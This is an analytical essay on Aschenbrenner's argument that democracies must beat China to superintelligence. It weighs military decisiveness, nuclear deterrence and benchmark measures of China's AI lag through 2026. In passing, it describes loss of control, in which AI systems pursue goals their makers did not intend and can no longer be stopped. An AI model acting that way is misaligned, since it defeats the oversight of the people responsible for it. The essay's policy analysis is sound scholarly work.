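# The argument that a coalition of democracies must beat China to superintelligence

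## What did the 2024 essay argue about China, and in what steps?

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, published a book-length essay online titled *Situational Awareness*. Its chapter on China, "The Free World Must Prevail", makes the race argument, which is that a coalition of democracies led by the United States must build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans, well before the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) does. Under this argument, the coalition should use its lead to manage the dangers of the technology, and should offer China a deal once it is clear who will win.

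An AI governance expert told Fortune that Aschenbrenner had presented well what was already common wisdom inside the leading labs. Investors, policymakers and national security officials passed the essay around.

Aschenbrenner, who is German, entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated as valedictorian at 19. He worked for the FTX Future Fund, the charitable foundation of cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried, until Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed in November 2022. In 2023 he joined OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, saying he had leaked internal information. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (June 2024), he said the "leak" was a brainstorming document he had shared with three outside researchers. He also said OpenAI had fired him rather than just warning him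 because of an earlier memo he had written and shown to board members, which called the company's defences against foreign theft badly inadequate. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that these security concerns led to his departure. The dispute matters here because theft from American labs is one of the two main ways Aschenbrenner expects China to catch up.

Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund of the same name alongside the essay, to bet on companies that stood to gain from AI. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, noted at the time that this made him "not a disinterested party". The fund held more than $1.5 billion by October 2025. In July 2026 it lost most of its value and sold its portfolio to the investment firm Citadel, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value*, and by early August it had returned to the market with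 a $400 million bet. According to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, he was considering rebuilding the fund in November, including a return to trading with borrowed money. None of this is strong evidence for or against his argument about China, because he could be right about superintelligence and still misjudge share prices.

Compute is the processing power, supplied by specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI systems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to follow soon after AGI, because AI research would be one of the first jobs that AGI takes over. He imagines the equivalent of 100 million automated researchers, which might do ten years' worth of research in one year. An intelligence explosion is this kind of rapid rise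 in capability, which begins when AI systems do the research that improves AI.

A side's lead is how long its rival would take to reach the same capability. During an intelligence explosion, a lead of the same length would give a much larger advantage. Aschenbrenner puts ordinary progress in algorithms at half an order of magnitude a year, which means that each year researchers can get the same result with about a third of the compute. If that progress were ten times faster, a year would bring five orders of magnitude, a factor of 100,000. A side two months ahead would then have methods nearly seven times as efficient as its rival's, compared with about 20 percent more efficient at the ordinary pace.

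### The argument in six steps

Aschenbrenner does not number his steps, but the chapter divides naturally into these:

1. Superintelligence will be militarily decisive. A country that has it a year or more before its rivals could use it for weapons research and gain a decisive military advantage, that is, superiority great enough to defeat a major power, including its nuclear deterrent, at acceptable cost. Aschenbrenner's comparison is the rout of Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. If the intelligence explosion is fast, he thinks that a lead of months might be enough.

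2. China can compete once it tries. In mid-2024 Aschenbrenner rated Chinese models as no better than those of second-tier American labs, but he did not think that the CCP had woken up to AGI. Once it did, it could outbuild the United States, since in the previous decade it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the whole American system has. It could also steal what it lacked, either the algorithms or the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, and so the finished product). Its home-made chips would cost more for the same performance, which he considered a nuisance and no more.

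3. An authoritarian victory could be permanent. Superintelligence would let a dictator do without the human soldiers, police and officials whose disloyalty has brought down dictators in the past.

4. A treaty between close rivals would collapse. Each side would be too tempted by breakout, a secret or sudden breach that puts the violator ahead before others can respond.

5. A lead of about two years leaves time for safety. The leader could stop for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to check that its systems were under control, or could turn over a large share of its compute to alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what their makers intend. With a lead of two months it could afford neither.

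6. The democracies must therefore win clearly, and then offer China a deal. In outline, they would leave China alone and share the benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on what it builds.

"Safety" in the fifth step covers two dangers. Aschenbrenner, who had just spent a year on superalignment, worries about loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend and can no longer be stopped. But he writes that, viewed historically, the greatest existential risk from AGI is that it will help people invent new means of mass killing: engineered pathogens, swarms of tiny armed drones, and nuclear weapons in far greater numbers. He wants the two years for that problem too, so his reasoning would call for a wide lead even if alignment turned out to be easy.

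### The case against rule by the CCP

The third step has two parts, a claim about dictatorship in general and a charge against one party.

Every past dictator has had to rely on people, who can mutiny, plot or change their minds. Aschenbrenner describes a robotic army and police that obey a single leader, and AI systems that assess every citizen for dissent, using lie detection that almost never fails. In his account, coups and uprisings would no longer be possible. He told Patel that a Gorbachev with private doubts about the system would never rise to the top of it. The subject is personal for him because his mother grew up in East Germany and his great-grandmother spent most of her life under its government, which imprisoned her son after he tried to cross the border on a motorcycle.

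No government has ever had such tools, so the claim is a conjecture. It is reasonable, though, because it is based on how dictatorships have ended and what would happen if each of those ways were blocked.

Aschenbrenner says he does not know the CCP's intentions, and he allows that it might behave responsibly abroad even if it had superintelligence. As evidence against this, he cites the tens of millions of deaths under Mao (whom the party still honours), the detention of a million Uyghurs, and the crushing of Hong Kong's freedoms. He also cites mass surveillance and censorship, pressure on families in China when a child protests overseas, Xi Jinping's indefinite rule, and the stated aim of taking Taiwan. He concludes that a good outcome under the CCP is possible, but that nobody should stake everything on it.

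He writes that he believes in freedom and democracy "because I don't know what the right values are", and he does not rest his case on the superiority of American values. Moral and political convictions that once seemed certain have often turned out to be wrong, and societies discovered this because dissenters could argue, experiment and compete. A party that decides what is true stops that process. With superintelligence, it could stop it permanently, leaving its own errors uncorrected.

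The appeal to error correction is a better argument than "our values are better", because it should persuade even a reader who thinks poorly of American values. But it applies to the United States as well as China. Aschenbrenner writes that anyone who wields superintelligence will be able to crush opposition and lock in a plan for humanity, and that the temptation to do so will be terrible. He hopes that the American constitutional tradition will hold. The argument therefore favours the democracies only to the extent that their institutions would restrain the people in charge of the winning system.

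### Which conclusions depend on which steps

Almost all of the argument depends on the claim that superintelligence is militarily decisive. Aschenbrenner contrasts it with stealth and hypersonic missiles, where he considers American leadership highly desirable but not strictly necessary, because strength elsewhere can make up for a gap. If superintelligence were like these technologies, arriving second would be a setback the United States could survive, and a country would gain much less by cheating on a treaty. People in China might still live under permanent dictatorship, which would be terrible, but the CCP could not impose it on anyone else.

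The argument for urgency depends on China being able to compete. If China could not catch up, the United States would have its two years without hurrying and could use them as it chose. Patel raised a version of this point with Aschenbrenner, asking whether he would still want a national project if the only competitors were countries such as Iran and North Korea, and they were far behind. He replied that labs would still need state-grade security, because Russia and others would try to steal the technology. But he conceded that if AGI had arrived in 2005, when America had no serious rival, there would have been more room to leave it to private companies.

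The argument for racing depends on a Chinese victory being permanent. Aschenbrenner says repeatedly that racing is dangerous, so accepting that danger makes sense only if the alternative is worse. A Chinese victory that later generations could undo would hardly justify a higher chance of war or of loss of control, but a permanent one might. However, loss of control could also be permanent, as could the results of a war fought with the new weapons, so permanence alone does not decide which risk to take.

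Even if all of this is true, the democracies need to win by a wide margin only if a treaty would fail and the leader would use its lead for safety work. A treaty that held would give both countries time to be careful without either having to win. If the leader raced ahead anyway, a two-year lead would be no safer than a two-month one.

The deal at the end is the most demanding step. China has to see that it has lost, believe what it is promised, and prefer the offer to a last attempt at sabotage or war. That last condition is in tension with the rest of the argument, because the more decisive superintelligence is, the stronger China's reason to attack before the other side has it fully in use. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that there will be a big incentive to disable an enemy's data centres during that window. He told Patel that the United States might have to protect its own by threatening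 nuclear retaliation, which he called a terrible option.

### Prediction and recommendation

Aschenbrenner says more than once that he is mainly describing what will happen. When Patel asked why anyone should start from a hawkish position rather than a cooperative one, he answered that much of the series is "primarily descriptive". In *The Project*, the chapter after the one on China, he predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will be running AGI development in some form, perhaps through contracts like those it has with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He writes there that his "main claim is not normative, but descriptive".

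That disclaimer fits the prediction that officials may take control of superintelligence whether or not anyone thinks they should, but not the chapter on China, where the key sentences are instructions. Aschenbrenner writes that the United States "must win", lock down its AI labs, and build its large computing clusters at home rather than in dictatorships that offer money. He also says the labs have a duty to work with the military and the intelligence agencies. Even *The Project* mixes advice with description. In it, Aschenbrenner calls a government project the only sane option, says an earlier start seems better than a later one, and wants the coalition to share the peaceful benefits with other countries. In the interview, he introduced the plan for China with "Here's what we should do". He said that before making the offer, the United States would need to have secured its secrets and built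 a cluster drawing 100 gigawatts, which he put at more than a fifth of American electricity production.

The two kinds of claim need different support. Evidence that Washington is taking over AI development would support the forecast without showing whether the takeover was wise. The claims are hardest to separate in the treaty step, where Aschenbrenner predicts that the two governments would not keep an agreement and bases his advice to seek a commanding lead on that prediction.

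### Two other versions from 2024

The heads of two leading AI companies made related arguments within months. Sam Altman of OpenAI published an op-ed in the Washington Post on July 25, 2024. *Sam Altman issues call to arms* (Ma, 2024) reports that he saw "no third option" between a global AI that the United States and its allies spread and open to others, and an authoritarian one. He called for a US-led coalition and proposed four steps: stronger security to keep the coalition's lead; far more data centres and power plants; a policy on AI exports and foreign investment; and new bodies to set global norms, with the organisation that manages internet domain names as one model.

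Altman's plan, published three months after his company fired Aschenbrenner, clearly overlaps with Aschenbrenner's, including in its emphasis on security. But the dangers that Ma reports are more ordinary. Authoritarian governments with the best AI could build better cyberweapons, tighten their hold at home and force companies to hand over user data. Ma doesn't list superintelligence that disarms a nuclear power. None of Altman's four steps includes an offer to China or sets aside part of the lead for safety work. The two men also differ over who should be in charge. Aschenbrenner thinks it would be mad to leave superintelligence to a start-up. Altman credited the American lead to a political system that lets companies, entrepreneurs and academics innovate, and GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* detected an undertone that the industry should regulate itself.

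Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) made an argument closer to the essay's. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, avoids the term AGI as imprecise and writes instead of "powerful AI", which he pictures as a country of geniuses in a data centre. He proposes an "entente", a term he credits to a forthcoming paper from the research organisation RAND. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly, and deny or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use military superiority as a stick and, as a carrot, offer a widening circle of countries a share in the benefits of AI in exchange for their support. Eventually the coalition's worst adversaries would be isolated and better off taking the same bargain.

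Amodei relies less than Aschenbrenner on an intelligence explosion. He expects AI to speed up AI research, but by less than people imagine, because experiments, hardware and human institutions would limit the effect. He would be content with a lead, "even just a temporary one", that the democracies might then be able to make durable. His reasons for wanting a lead also differ from Aschenbrenner's. When he describes the entente, he talks about protecting democracies from being overpowered and preventing abuses inside authoritarian countries, and does not mention gaining time for alignment research. Blocking adversaries' access to chips is central to his plan. Aschenbrenner also praised the American export controls, but he expected China to get round them and worried more about electricity and theft.

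Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's plans look alike until China has to decide whether to accept. The two men disagree most sharply over what happens to China afterwards. Aschenbrenner would promise not to interfere in its affairs, and told Patel that the new order would let the Chinese "do what they want". Amodei wants the coalition to promote democracy. He hopes for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment the Soviet Union fell. He suggests that democracies could supply information and AI services that autocracies would be technically unable to block, including tools to help dissidents undermine repressive governments. A CCP leader would have good reason to see that as an attempt to bring down the party.

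The Decoder reports that Amodei's central demand in a later essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", was that democracies use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

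## Would a lead in superintelligence be militarily decisive?

Aschenbrenner describes how superintelligence might give one country a decisive military advantage. Billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best humans, would work on weapons day and night. Once they had solved robotics, machines could do physical work too, robot factories would multiply, and the leading country's economy might grow by tens of percent a year. That country would then have better weapon designs than its rivals and could build far more weapons. He suggests it might build millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

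The last and hardest step is overcoming nuclear deterrence. Nuclear powers deter one another by keeping weapons that would survive an attack, many on submarines and mobile launchers, so that they can strike back. Aschenbrenner thinks the leader could take that ability away. In his account, better sensors would find mobile launchers and even the quietest submarines. Mouse-sized drones would cross the border undetected, locate the other side's nuclear forces and sabotage them. Thousands of interceptors for every missile would stop any that were still launched. If the intelligence explosion were fast enough, he thinks the first superintelligent systems might win before any factories were ready, for example by shutting down a less advanced military through hacking.

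He concedes that science may have unknown limits and that many frictions could slow all this down. But he thinks the advantage would be decisive even without "godlike advances", and he uses the 1991 Gulf War to show why.

### The Gulf War comparison

In Aschenbrenner's account, the US-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks.

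The war was as one-sided as these figures suggest. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996) puts the coalition's losses at 240 out of 795,000 troops, less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967. But the 100 hours are misleading, because they cover only the ground war, which followed almost six weeks of bombing. The U.S. Army's figure of 3,000 tanks destroyed covers both air and ground operations, and Biddle estimates that air attacks had already destroyed about 48 percent of Iraq's tanks in the theatre before the ground war began.

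Biddle also doubts that technology alone explains the result. The US Marines fought mostly in tanks from the 1960s, without the Army's night sights or modern armour, yet lost fewer tanks than the Army. At the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, American units with the same modern tanks used in Iraq almost always lose to a well-drilled opposing force that simulates older Soviet tanks.

Iraqi mistakes mattered a great deal. Biddle examines the Battle of 73 Easting, in which nine American tanks and 12 lighter armoured vehicles destroyed 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. The Iraqis had parked behind loose piles of sand, which gave away their positions from thousands of metres away and barely slowed a tank round. Their forward observers sent no warning. Many crews seem to have mistaken the first explosions for an air raid and left their vehicles for the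 shelters. Biddle concludes that advanced weapons and Iraqi mistakes multiplied each other's effects, and that against a competent defender the coalition's casualties would probably have reached or exceeded prewar forecasts.

In the Gulf War, a technological lead of 20 years or more produced a rout, but against an enemy that fought badly. Aschenbrenner could answer that superintelligence would supply skill as well as weapons, and would find mistakes in any defence. That may be true, but the Gulf War isn't evidence for it.

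The war offers even less support for the argument when it comes to nuclear weapons. Iraq had none, but it fired Scud missiles from mobile launchers at Israel and Saudi Arabia, so the coalition had to try to find the launchers and intercept the missiles, two tasks that Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to master. *Readying for the Storm*, a chapter in the US Army's official history, describes the hunt for the launchers as the one major digression in an otherwise smooth air campaign. The coalition controlled the skies, yet more than five weeks after the bombing began, a Scud killed 28 American reservists in their barracks. Estimates of how many Scuds American Patriot missiles intercepted differ, but one study put the figure at 89 percent of those aimed at Saudi Arabia and 44 percent of those aimed at Israel.

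Such rates were tolerable because the warheads were conventional. Aschenbrenner's other example has the same weakness. He notes that Israel and its allies stopped 99 percent of the 300 missiles in an Iranian attack, so about three got through. If those had carried nuclear warheads, Israel could have lost three cities.

### How much technology a lead is worth

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to bring a century's worth of military progress in less than a decade. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the researchers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century of technological progress in a decade is likely if developers keep scaling up AI. It also cites a 2023 survey of AI experts, in which more than half of those who answered gave at least even odds that technology would advance over ten times faster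 within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks.

If a century of progress takes ten years, each year of lead is worth ten years of technology at the ordinary pace. A two-year lead is then worth 20 years, the lower end of the range Aschenbrenner gives for the coalition's lead in the Gulf War. A one-year lead, which he thinks might be enough, is worth ten years, and a two-month lead is worth about 20 months. For two months to be worth 20 years, progress would have to run at 120 times the ordinary pace, so that a century took ten months. His claim that a lead of months could be decisive is therefore plausible only if the explosion is much faster than his own figure of a century in a decade, or if it produces a weapon so powerful that a small technological gap is enough.

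If progress were only three times faster than usual, a two-year lead would be worth six years and a two-month lead six months.

A new weapon also takes time to test and produce. The table gives the gap between the weapons each side has in service when the second country reaches superintelligence. It leaves out progress made before the first country reached it.

| Pace of progress | Time to test and produce | Two-year lead | Two-month lead |
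|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times ordinary | None | 20 years | 20 months |
| 3 times ordinary | None | 6 years | 6 months |
| 10 times ordinary | One year | 10 years | Nothing |
| 3 times ordinary | One year | 3 years | Nothing |

A delay that affects both sides equally only postpones the gap. Because the rival would also have to wait for new weapons, the leader in the third row would still reach its full 20-year advantage, but a year later. By then, the rival would have had its own superintelligence for a year and could have used it for anything that doesn't need a factory, such as securing its computer networks.

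Unequal delays are more serious. If the leader takes two years to turn a design into a working weapon and the rival takes one, the leader loses a year of its lead, which is equivalent to ten years of technology. If China can outbuild the United States, as Aschenbrenner thinks, its manufacturing could make up for some of its lag in research.

The vast production Aschenbrenner expects would also take more time than the lead provides. An economy that grows by 30 percent a year is about 70 percent larger after two years. That is a large margin, but far too small to supply thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Robot production might grow much faster than the economy as a whole, especially if a government gave it priority. But he allows up to a decade for the leader's economy to far outgrow the others, and a rival only two years behind would begin its own industrial explosion long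 before then.

### Invention, adoption and theft

Ding and Dafoe (2021) argue in *Engines of Power* that electricity is a better precedent for AI than nuclear weapons. Electricity is a general-purpose technology, meaning it keeps improving, spreads into almost every activity, and pays off mainly when people redesign other things around it. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The main gains came after they rebuilt their plants so that each machine had its own motor.

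Ding and Dafoe argue that armed forces absorb such technologies just as slowly, and that those backed by the strongest civilian industry benefit most. In 1904 Russia's military pioneered the use of electronic countermeasures in combat, but the country's electrical industry was too weak for it to take full advantage of its head start. Russia took until 1930 to produce as much electricity per person as Britain had in 1910.

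The electric dynamo dates from 1871, but electricity first played a notable part in a major war more than 40 years later, in the First World War. If superintelligence made adoption ten times faster, it would still take over four years, twice the lead that Aschenbrenner wants. He could reply that automated engineers would redesign everything at once and that robots need no retraining. That reply is fair for factories but weaker for armies and governments, as the political scientist James Fearon argues in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND. He writes that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm requires thousands of small decisions by people with different goals and knowledge. He suspects that the biggest military gains will go to whoever uses AI to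 make its arms industry far more efficient, which depends more on government and society than on the AI.

A lead can still be valuable. Ding and Dafoe think a country with a strong industrial base can pull further ahead, contrary to the common view that general-purpose technologies spread quickly and let laggards catch up. But they cast doubt on the idea that a country could win within a couple of years by inventing first, against a rival with an industrial base as large as China's.

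Theft could shorten the lead. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. Aschenbrenner, who sees theft as one of China's main ways to catch up, thinks someone could convey the key algorithms in an hour-long call. With stolen weights, China could start its own intelligence explosion, and might finish first if it took less care. If progress ran at ten times the ordinary pace, a rival that copied every new system within a month would never be more than ten months of ordinary progress behind in its designs. It would still need chips to run the stolen systems and factories to make what they designed. A leader already producing new weapons would therefore keep part of its advantage, but one with only better AI could lose nearly all of it.

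### Would nuclear deterrents survive?

Even a 20-year lead might not be decisive against a nuclear power. Fearon points out that nuclear weapons let a country destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army. North Korea has 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion by anyone. Neither massive economic growth nor superb battlefield drones would change that. The country in the lead would need either a first strike that eliminated any real chance of retaliation or an almost perfect defence, and Fearon thinks superintelligence is unlikely to provide either.

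A first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at the same time, and thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right. If an attacker has 100 targets and an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one, it will destroy all of them only 37 percent of the time. If it improves its chance against each target to 99.9 percent, it will succeed about 90 percent of the time, which still leaves almost a one in ten chance of nuclear retaliation. The attacker could test parts of the system in advance, for example by hunting its own submarines, but it could not rehearse the whole operation or test how another country's commanders would behave.

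The defender could also make the task harder. Fearon lists a series of countermeasures, most of which need no superintelligence. It could:

- Multiply decoys. Fearon draws here on work by Edward Geist, who argues that no computer, however good, could solve the resulting problem of combining sensor data.
- Move submarines into inland waters such as Lake Baikal or China's Lake Qinghai, where enemy anti-submarine forces cannot reach them.
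- Cut its command systems off from outside networks, and programme its missiles before launch so that there is no signal to hijack.
- Use hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably, or avoid missile defences altogether by smuggling small bombs into the enemy's country.

Russia has already done something of this kind. It has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that travels long distances underwater, apparently partly because of concerns about American missile defence.

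Aschenbrenner argues that the leader could defend against missiles by firing large numbers of interceptors. If it fired ten at each missile, and each had an independent, even chance of hitting, only about one missile in a thousand would get through. But interceptors can all miss for the same reason. In the 1991 Gulf War, Scuds often broke up in flight and Patriots targeted the largest fragment instead of the warhead, so firing more Patriots would have repeated the error.

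Fearon's case is weaker on timing. He concedes that a defender would benefit from time to build and adjust, and that an AI able to find every flaw in an enemy's networks could disable the enemy's command systems for a while. Some countermeasures, like decoys, might take months, but a new class of torpedo takes years. A country that realised late how far behind it was could run out of time. The countermeasures could also leave everyone less safe even if they preserved the deterrent, because hidden bombs and missiles that nobody can recall make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

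Nobody can specify what a superintelligence could do. Fearon objects that if it may do anything physics allows, planning becomes pointless. Racing would also make little sense, because no country could trust even its own government with such power. His objection is a good reason not to base policy on imaginary weapons, but it does not show that no such weapon will exist. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people who speculate about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

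Other analysts are just as unsure. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, published by West Point's Modern War Institute, grants that the first country to reach superintelligence might gain a "wonder weapon" that defeats cyber defences and disables enemy command systems. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, grants that Aschenbrenner could be right about deterrence but suggests that arsenals might prove quite resistant. The uncertainty is partly due to how few people know both AI and nuclear deterrence well. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told 80,000 Hours that AI experts are not experts on nuclear deterrence, and that nuclear experts do not necessarily follow the latest advances in AI.

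On balance, Fearon is more convincing about a deliberate first strike. The attacker would need to be almost certain that an untried attack would succeed, because the defender could retaliate with only a few surviving warheads. His argument does less to rule out blackmail, because a government that doubted its own deterrent might give in without being attacked. That government might also attack the leading side's data centres first, even if its fears were mistaken.

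### The conditions that must hold

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, identify two requirements for a decisive advantage: a very rapid leap in military capability, and the ability to undermine nuclear deterrents. If capability improved gradually, they argue, rivals could keep rough parity with projects of their own. The problems of production, theft and adaptation add three more, so that the full list is:

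1. *Superintelligence makes weapons research many times faster, and does so abruptly.* Observers could see some of this coming. AI would first speed up AI research, and then fields that depend on experiments and hardware. If the second group lagged far behind the first, weapons research probably would too.

2. *The leader can produce and deploy new weapons before its lead runs out.* This is the easiest condition to check in advance, because robot output, factory construction and the time it takes an army to bring a new system into service are all hard to hide.

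3. *The lead survives.* Researchers can measure the gap between the two countries' public models, but not the gap between secret ones, and a successful theft might go unnoticed.

4. *The new weapons work against every part of the rival's deterrent at once.* Navies can find out whether they are able to track submarines, and armies can test interceptors against decoys. They would probably keep the most important results secret, and no test could cover the whole operation.

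5. *The rival neither adapts nor attacks in time.* Some preparations would be visible, such as new kinds of delivery system. How a frightened government would behave is much harder to foresee.

If each of the five conditions had a 70 percent chance of holding and they were independent, all five would hold only 17 percent of the time. The true figure would be higher because the conditions are correlated: a very fast intelligence explosion would make several of them more likely together. Still, someone who finds every step plausible should be a good deal less confident that all five hold.

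If only the fourth condition failed, a lead could still matter a great deal. Fearon expects AI to make conventional weapons more effective, and he thinks early users might seize or hold territory that a nuclear opponent does not regard as vital. His example is China using better targeting to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. This gives the United States a strong reason not to fall behind, but a much weaker reason to accept a higher risk of losing control of AI in order to reach superintelligence first, because a country that came second could still refuse to surrender.

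## How close is China to the United States in AI?

By mid-2026, the best Chinese models were four to eight months behind the best publicly available American models on most broad tests, and some analysts thought the gap had almost closed. Aschenbrenner wants a lead of two years.

In June 2024 he made four claims about what China could do:

- Chinese models were at best as good as those of second-tier American labs.
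- China's 7-nanometre chips would be good enough, though they would cost two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance. (The number names a generation of manufacturing, and newer generations have lower numbers.)
- China could build power plants, and so the largest data centres, faster than the United States.
- Western algorithms might soon be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, but China would steal them unless the labs improved their security.

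The claim about electricity has held up best, and the one about algorithms worst.

### From DeepSeek to Kimi K3

Aschenbrenner's low opinion of Chinese models was fair when he wrote. He noted that Yi-Large, from the Chinese start-up 01.AI, seemed about as good as GPT-4 more than a year after OpenAI released GPT-4. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, later found a similar gap. On its capability index, no Chinese model overtook GPT-4 until May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release.

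On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released R1, a reasoning model. Such models work through a problem at length before answering, and OpenAI had released the first of them only four months earlier. R1 scored 139 on Epoch AI's index, between OpenAI's o1-mini (137) and o1 (143). DeepSeek published its method and let anyone download the weights. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in a day, as investors asked whether AI needed so many of its chips. The cost that alarmed them, less than $6 million, covered only the final training run of the model underneath R1, not DeepSeek's hardware, salaries or earlier experiments.

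Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, says R1 succeeded because DeepSeek switched to reasoning models sooner than many American companies did. But every frontier model on Epoch AI's index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025.

Three Chinese releases in 2026 came closer. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April, Z.ai (a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI) released GLM-5.2 in June, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July. All three models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them.

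Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, drew the most attention. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks* reported that only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which put Moonshot ahead of every other American lab. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat both models in a test of front-end coding, the work of building the parts of a website that users see. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled his report on the model "China has caught up in frontier AI". Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University was more cautious, and Chan and Castillo's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (September 2026) quoted her as calling the gap "narrow and fragile".

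### Measuring the lag in months

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. It measures China's lag on a given day by finding the last date when the leading American model scored no more than one point higher than the best Chinese model of that day. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scores 151.6. The best American models scored about 150 until November 18, 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5. K2.6 was therefore five months behind.

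Chinese AI models lagged American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to late 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. This is a rough proxy for the gap between the countries, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed.

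The US government has its own testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. They borrow a method from educational testing and treat models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)),

so a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and then looks for the date when American models had the same ability.

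CAISI (2026) estimated a lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro scored 800, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, scored 1,260. Every 400 points on CAISI's scale multiplies the odds of success by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has a 93 percent chance. DeepSeek's own figures had suggested a lag of only two months.

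Two months later the gap was smaller. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model about level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, GLM-5.2 matched a model four months older.

Lambert thinks Kimi K3 cut the gap to three to five months, down from earlier estimates of six to nine. The China researcher Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that China's top models lagged by "several months or more".

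| Source | Chinese models | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best model at each date, 2023 to late 2025 | Capability index | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, January to May 2026 | Capability index | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Nine benchmarks in five fields | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Science, mathematics, software and cyber | 6 months |
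| Interconnects | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Lambert's judgement | 3 to 5 months |

CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap is more believable than DeepSeek's estimate of two months, because CAISI chose its benchmarks for V4 Pro before it saw the results, while DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report. CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. CAISI does have a stake in the result, though. When it published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, its parent agency, NIST, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that the report showed "American AI dominates".

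All these figures measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now, which can differ from the time China will need to catch up. In the period when open-weight models lagged by four months, they were 8 points behind on the index. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that pace it would take almost seven months to gain 8 points.

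### Why the figures can mislead

Newspapers often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look smaller than it is. Business Today (2026) reported that, according to Stanford University's AI Index, the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026. Rogelberg (2026) explained in Fortune that the figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. The top ratings are around 1,500, so 2.7 percent is about 40 points. With that lead, the top model would win about 56 percent of votes against its rival. The percentage means little because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. The vote share is more informative, but it reflects what ordinary users prefer in a chat, and many of their questions are too easy to separate the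 best models.

Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, the state newspaper China Daily put it at about 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The gap is probably narrowing, since the lag in months has also fallen, but nobody can convert these percentages into a length of time.

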